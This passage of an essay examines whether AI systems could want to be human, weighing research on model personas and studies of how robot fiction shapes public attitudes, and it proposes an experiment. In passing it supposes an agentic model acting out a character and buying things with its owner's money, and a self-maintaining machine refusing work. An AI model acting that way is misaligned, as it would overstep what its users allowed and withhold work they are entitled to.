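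The study of the Assistant Axis gives them some support. If imitating a character's wants meant having them, a model that played 275 characters would have to want both what the angel wants and what the demon wants, which it can't. Shanahan and colleagues go further and say the underlying model has no goals of its own, even simulated ones. They think it is "role-play all the way down", but are unsure how far this applies after further training.

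People who expect human-like values can reply that further training is what matters. Developers choose one of the many characters a model could play and reinforce it until it turns up in nearly every conversation. If Lu and colleagues are right, they build it out of helpful human characters. A persona that is nearly always present, and that shapes what the model will and won't do, more plausibly has wants than one that appears because a journalist asked about its shadow self. Mazeika and colleagues take this kind of view. They think models already have value systems, and that much of what those systems have in common comes from the text the models were trained on.

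Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to behave as if they want things, because wanting things helps a machine succeed whether or not it resembles us. Someone playing a strong chess program can best predict its moves by asking which one is most likely to win, and Yudkowsky and Soares would predict the behavior of future AIs in the same way. The disagreement is about which part of the training will matter most as machines become more capable. We should expect some human-like wants if it is the human text and the friendly character. If it is the reward for succeeding at difficult tasks, the friendly character may turn out to be superficial.

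The current evidence seems to favour a middle position. The text that models are trained on clearly gives them human-like characters to draw on, and developers can make one of these characters fairly stable. But Lu and colleagues found that training ties a model to that character only loosely. None of this makes the wish to be human especially likely, since a model that had taken on ordinary human values would want things like fairness and good company.

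The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects the idea that computers want anything. In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), his response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he argues that any computer is in principle a Turing machine, a device that follows simple instructions to turn an input into an output. He allows that such a machine's behaviour can be far too complicated to understand. Rice's theorem is, roughly, that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. But he warns that our inability to understand a program isn't evidence that it has desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he says, that is "a property of its training".

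Fortnow is right that we can't infer desires from complexity. But our own wants are a property of evolution and upbringing in much the same sense, and we don't think this makes them unreal. One of his readers asks whether he thinks human brains do something fundamentally different from computing, and if not, why computing couldn't give rise to desires. Another mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Fortnow doesn't say in his post what brains have that computers lack.

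Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta interviewed, thinks that wanting begins with having to keep oneself going. A living cell must take in food and hold itself together or it will die, so things in its surroundings are good or bad for it. Nothing a language model writes affects whether the model continues to exist. For a machine to care about its survival, Di Paolo says, "It would have to have a body," by which he means parts that depend on each other and can fail, rather than arms and legs.

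If he is right, Bing's chatbot could not have wanted a human body, because it would already have needed a body of some kind to want anything. He thinks a machine that met his conditions would have needs of its own and would often refuse to work. He imagines it overheating and asking whether the job could wait until tomorrow. Such a machine might still not want to be human, since cells and petunias keep themselves alive without wanting that.

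Part of the difficulty is that the ordinary words for what chatbots do come from descriptions of people. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as though they were people. They counted an abstract if "he" or "she" would fit the system better than "it" in any sentence. Among abstracts about language models, the share rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% at the end of 2024. They accept that wording is an imperfect guide to what researchers believe, and that thinking of models in human terms has sometimes been useful. But they list reading human intentions into human-like behaviour as one of five assumptions that hold the field back.

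Shanahan and colleagues see a limit to how much it matters in practice whether a model is pretending to have a wish. A model that only writes messages can do no more with a pretended wish than Bing's chatbot did, but developers also let models send email and use bank accounts. A model playing a character like Bubs, the robot who saves up for skin grafts in *Space Sweepers*, could order some with its owner's money, and the owner would lose the money even if the model was only acting.

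## Whether audiences take the stories as forecasts

Safety writers worry that robots like Data teach people to expect the wrong things from machines. This is a claim about audiences, so it could be false even if those writers are right about machines. It also doesn't depend on what the stories' creators intended.

### Yudkowsky's argument about fictional evidence

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky says that when he tries to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply is about *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He accepts that these people don't believe the films, but he thinks the films mislead them anyway.

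Part of the trouble is that a story has to be definite. A forecaster can say she doesn't know, or assign probabilities to several outcomes. Yudkowsky illustrates what a novel written this way would look like with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Few people would read a whole book like that, so authors choose. The reader gets many guesses combined into one picture, with a short name for all of them.

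A familiar story makes it easy to consider a specific future without the evidence needed to single it out. Yudkowsky explains this in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Suppose it takes 100 bits to pick out the future in *The Matrix* from all the alternatives. Someone with 98 bits would have four possibilities left and need only two more bits to choose between them. But a person who asks whether machines will keep us in capsules has started at that stage without any of the 98. The prediction that robots will want to be human is less detailed and needs fewer bits, but a person who got the idea from Data in *Star Trek* has also skipped the evidence for singling it out.

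The available stories also limit which futures people choose between. Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, so David is one of the two options. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Perkowitz's *Digital People* (2004) has a chapter on the future of artificial beings titled "Frankenstein's Creature or Commander Data?"

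People who start from a film when making a forecast have to adjust away from it. Yudkowsky cites findings that glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates, and asks how much harm a two-hour film could do. He expects the effect to be hard to undo, even with deliberate effort.

Yudkowsky also thinks people treat films as history. He points out that nobody who had seen *The Terminator* hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its nuclear war, but people do ask whether building a very smart AI didn't lead to nuclear war in the film, as if it were a past event. He once made the same mistake himself. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character didn't exist.

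Perkowitz also uses fiction as evidence when he argues that artificial beings may need to grow up among people. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner and Turing, then says that Frankenstein's creature suffered from a lack of social education and that Yod, an android in a Marge Piercy novel, shows the value of having one. Yod isn't evidence for this, because Piercy decided how he would turn out. But Perkowitz would have reached the same conclusion without Yod, so a writer's use of a fictional example doesn't show that their view came from fiction.

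Yudkowsky's essay has this weakness too. His evidence about AI in particular is mostly his own conversations, and people who bring up *Terminator* may only be looking for something they have in common with him. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) makes a similar accusation against people who fear superintelligence. It traces their fear to a story trope at least as old as a 1965 Arthur C. Clarke story, in which a complex system suddenly wakes up with a survival instinct and a need to dominate. Yudkowsky doesn't expect machines to be vengeful, and he has separate arguments for the danger. Still, the blog's complaint about him has the same form as his complaint about everyone else, and neither is based on a survey.

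### What the wish would lead people to expect

Most of Yudkowsky's examples are frightening machines. Someone who treated Andrew, David and Data as history would draw different lessons, probably these:

- **Machines admire us.** If clever robots look up to people, we needn't worry much about what they will do when they are stronger than we are.
- **A dangerous machine is one without feelings.** If good robots long for emotions, a flat and mechanical manner is the warning sign, and a chatbot that talks warmly about its feelings seems safe.
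- **A machine that doesn't long to be human has no claim to consideration.** Andrew wins his rights by wanting to be a man badly enough to die for it, so a machine that was happy as it was might seem to have forfeited them.

These lessons are inferences from the plots, and nobody seems to have tested whether audiences learn any of them from stories about the wish. Two of the episodes might even teach an attentive viewer the opposite of the second and third lessons. In one, Lore has the emotions that Data lacks, and he tries to feed the crew to a monster. In the other, Louvois protects Data without declaring him human.

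### What people say about AI when asked

In the most useful survey, *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) questioned 1,078 people in Britain online, weighting the answers to represent the population. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. About 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing things like learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Some just wrote that it was scary or creepy.

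Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. They named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* most often, with six mentions, against two each for *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. The film's lead may partly reflect the wording of the question, because the researchers had just asked people to describe "Artificial Intelligence", which is part of the film's title. It is therefore weak evidence that David's story shapes what people expect of AI. Cave and colleagues say the number of mentions is too small to support any conclusion.

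Whether people mention a film is also an unreliable sign of whether it influenced them. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people use computers, quotes a study in which most participants responded to the term "AI" by describing science fiction films they had seen. The wording and setting of the question probably affect such answers a great deal.

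Cave and colleagues then showed all participants eight common hopes and fears about AI. None was about machines wanting to be human. The closest was the reverse idea, that AI might enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human. Only 13% had heard of it, the lowest figure for any of the eight.

The fear that computers would become more powerful than us was familiar to 44% of respondents, and far more people were concerned about it (45%) than excited (7%). The researchers had meant the idea of AI as "the perfect friend" to be a hope, but 30% were concerned about it and 11% excited. These answers don't suggest that stories about affectionate robots have made the British trust machines. But the survey was done before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and the answers might be different now.

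Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British Science Association poll in which 46% of people opposed giving robots or AI a personality, and 36% thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival.

More recent surveys are less informative about film robots because survey designers have deliberately moved away from general questions. Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticizes research for usually treating AI as a single thing. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* explains that interviewers for the survey behind that report asked in November 2024 about particular uses in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance. Such questions are sensible for making policy on face recognition, but the answers can't show whether people expect machines to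 admire them.

### What happens when people read or watch a robot story

Surveys can't separate the effect of stories from everything else in people's lives, so some researchers have given people stories and measured what changed.

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel tested whether reading a story about a robot changes how people respond to it. They ran the study at a technology museum in Austria with Telenoid, a puppet-sized robot that transmits a human operator's voice, expressions and gestures. Before meeting it, visitors read a short story with Telenoid as the main character, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), the operator didn't know which visitors had read what. Visitors who had read the story found the robot more appealing and more human-like than the others did.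 Mara and Appel report that these visitors also found it less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human. The paper's abstract gives 75 participants and OnFiction gives 72, so there were about 25 in each group.

This is decent evidence that a story can change how people feel about a real robot they meet minutes later, and that a leaflet with the facts may not. It is weaker evidence about false beliefs, because a person was talking through Telenoid and the visitors who found it human-like weren't entirely wrong.

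In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either the whole of *Robot and Frank*, a film about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a science fiction comedy without robots. Afterwards the students rated statements about service robots on a five-point scale. On average, those who had seen *Robot and Frank* rated themselves one point higher on having a clear idea of what such robots were for, and the gap was almost the same about two weeks later.

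Students who saw the film were hardly any more willing to use a robot, though, with a difference of 0.16 of a point and a margin of error of about half a point either way. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt more comfortable with robots in their own lives, and those students were more willing to use one. But they assigned only which film students watched, so the links from clarity to comfort and from comfort to willingness are correlations. They suggest that a clearer idea of robots may also put some people off.

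The film's robot cares for Frank conscientiously but doesn't wish to be human, and it tells him that it knows it isn't alive. The students' clearer idea of robots therefore came from a story without the trope.

Appel and colleagues also describe earlier experiments that support part of Yudkowsky's case. People who had just read a story used information from it to answer general knowledge questions, even when that information was wrong. When researchers put the same information in a fantastic setting, readers still used it, but less often. So people pick up beliefs from fiction without meaning to, though they may be a little more careful when the setting is fantastic.

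Political scientists have looked for effects on opinion and found fewer than they expected. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing in Good Authority, describe a survey of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They first asked half the sample which science fiction films they had seen, then asked about the weapons. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. Being reminded of films such as *Terminator* did not make people more opposed to the weapons, and calling them "killer robots" made no difference either.

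The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction, who were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were asked about films first. People who watch dozens of robot films probably differ from others in many ways, so the films may not have caused their opposition. But Young and Carpenter chose the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among fans who were asked about films first looks like an effect of the reminder. This suggests Yudkowsky may be right about the sort of people who come to talk to him about AI, but wrong about the public.

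A story's plot is also an unreliable guide to what its audience will learn. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The researchers found no evidence that the stories made readers distrust politics or feel powerless, though people commonly suppose that dystopian fiction does both. Guessing the effects of dystopias from their plots would have given the wrong answer, and I have guessed at the effects of the wish to become human in the same way.

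### Robots that seem to feel, or look too much like us

A robot that wants to be human has at least one feeling and wants to be more like us. Researchers have studied how people react to feelings and human likeness in robots, though usually with pictures, videos or real machines instead of stories.

The best-known idea here is the uncanny valley. People like robots more as they look more human, but find them eerie when they are nearly but not quite convincing. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals’ Need for Structure* found this pattern in two experiments, with 226 and 336 people, using images that changed gradually from one form to another.

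Yam et al. (2021) argue that human-like robots are eerie partly because people attribute feelings to them. A humanoid robot seemed less uncanny to people who were told to think of it as lacking feelings, and the same was true of hotel guests who met real robots in Japan. This counts against the idea that audiences have learned to fear machines without feelings.

Other researchers have found nearly the reverse. Koschate, Potter and colleagues report that very human-like robots seem eerie because they bring thoughts of death to mind, and that a robot seems less eerie if it displays emotions in a social setting. *Anti Robot Speciesism*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which people watched videos that made them more or less inclined to believe that robots could have conscious minds. Those who were more inclined to believe it expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant with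 robot staff, and were more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation for a donation. They also saw robots as a greater threat to what makes humans distinctive.

The results may be compatible. Yam's participants reacted to machines that look roughly human, while the videos were about robots that would be perfectly human-like. According to the uncanny valley theory, a machine with feelings becomes acceptable again once it is completely convincing. But this explanation is a guess, and the studies differ in many other ways.

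People seem to be less welcoming of robots that resemble humans. Ackerman's *Study: Nobody Wants Social Robots That Look Like Humans* reports research suggesting that such robots threaten people's sense of their own identity, though it involved a fairly small group of Italian students. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues found that people saw a very human-like robot as a threat mainly when they learned that robots could outperform humans. In Asimov's story, market researchers at U.S. Robots had warned of something similar.

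This makes it harder to predict how the wish affects an audience. The robot's admiration may reassure people, as safety writers expect. But the robot also wants to remove the difference between us and it, and the people in these experiments disliked that. Stories like Andrew's include both reactions, since the Martins love him and the legislators would rather he stayed a robot.

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 people about eleven rights that future machines might have. The way the researchers introduced the subject significantly changed people's views of it, so a moving film could probably change them too, but the study didn't test films.

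### An experiment on the wish itself

None of these researchers varied whether the robot wanted to be human, and no published study seems to have done so, though it would be easy to do. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) recommend assigning people to controlled variations of an imagined future and measuring how their attitudes and behaviour differ. They think experimenters have avoided this because it is hard to be sure that reactions to an imaginary technology are valid.

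Suppose the story is about a robot gardener who pulls a child out of a pond. It needs four versions:

| | The robot wants to be human | The robot wants to grow a blue rose |
|---|---|---|
| **It cares about the child** | It dives in because it is frightened for her, and hopes to be a person one day | It dives in because it is frightened for her, and goes back to its roses |
| **It doesn't care** | It dives in because its instructions require it, and hopes to be a person one day | It dives in because its instructions require it, and goes back to its roses |

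The robot has to want something in every version, because otherwise readers might be responding to its having any ambition at all. The rows separate the wish to become human from fondness for people, so that we could tell which of the two affected readers.

The experimenters would then ask about real AI, not the gardener. They could ask how likely it is that a very advanced AI would care what happened to people, and whether readers would rather trust their savings to a system that talks about its feelings or one that doesn't. They could also ask whether it would be wrong to delete an AI that had asked to keep running and had no interest in being human. Some participants should answer two weeks later, as in the *Robot and Frank* study.

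If the safety writers are right, readers of both stories in the left-hand column should expect more goodwill from real machines, including readers of the one in which the gardener doesn't care about the child. If only the stories with a caring gardener have that effect, the problem is friendly robots in general rather than the wish to be human.

The experiment would have to be much bigger than the earlier ones. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, using the usual 5% standard for ruling out luck, each group needs about this many people:

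*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

A single short story probably has a small effect, perhaps *d* = 0.2. To detect it reliably, the experimenters would need 392 people who read about the wish and 392 who don't, or 196 for each of the four versions. With 28 people in a group, about as many as watched each film in Appel's study, they could reliably detect only a large difference, about *d* = 0.75 or more.

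Even 784 readers couldn't settle the whole question, because nearly all of them would already know *Pinocchio* and many would know Data. The experiment would measure the effect of one more story on people who had grown up with the trope. Finding no difference could mean that the wish is harmless, or that earlier stories had already influenced the readers. A short story is also likely to have much less influence than seven seasons of television. Rahwan and colleagues suggest more immersive methods for studies like this. Participants could spend half an hour talking to a chatbot that plays the gardener, and then decide how much of their payment to let it invest.
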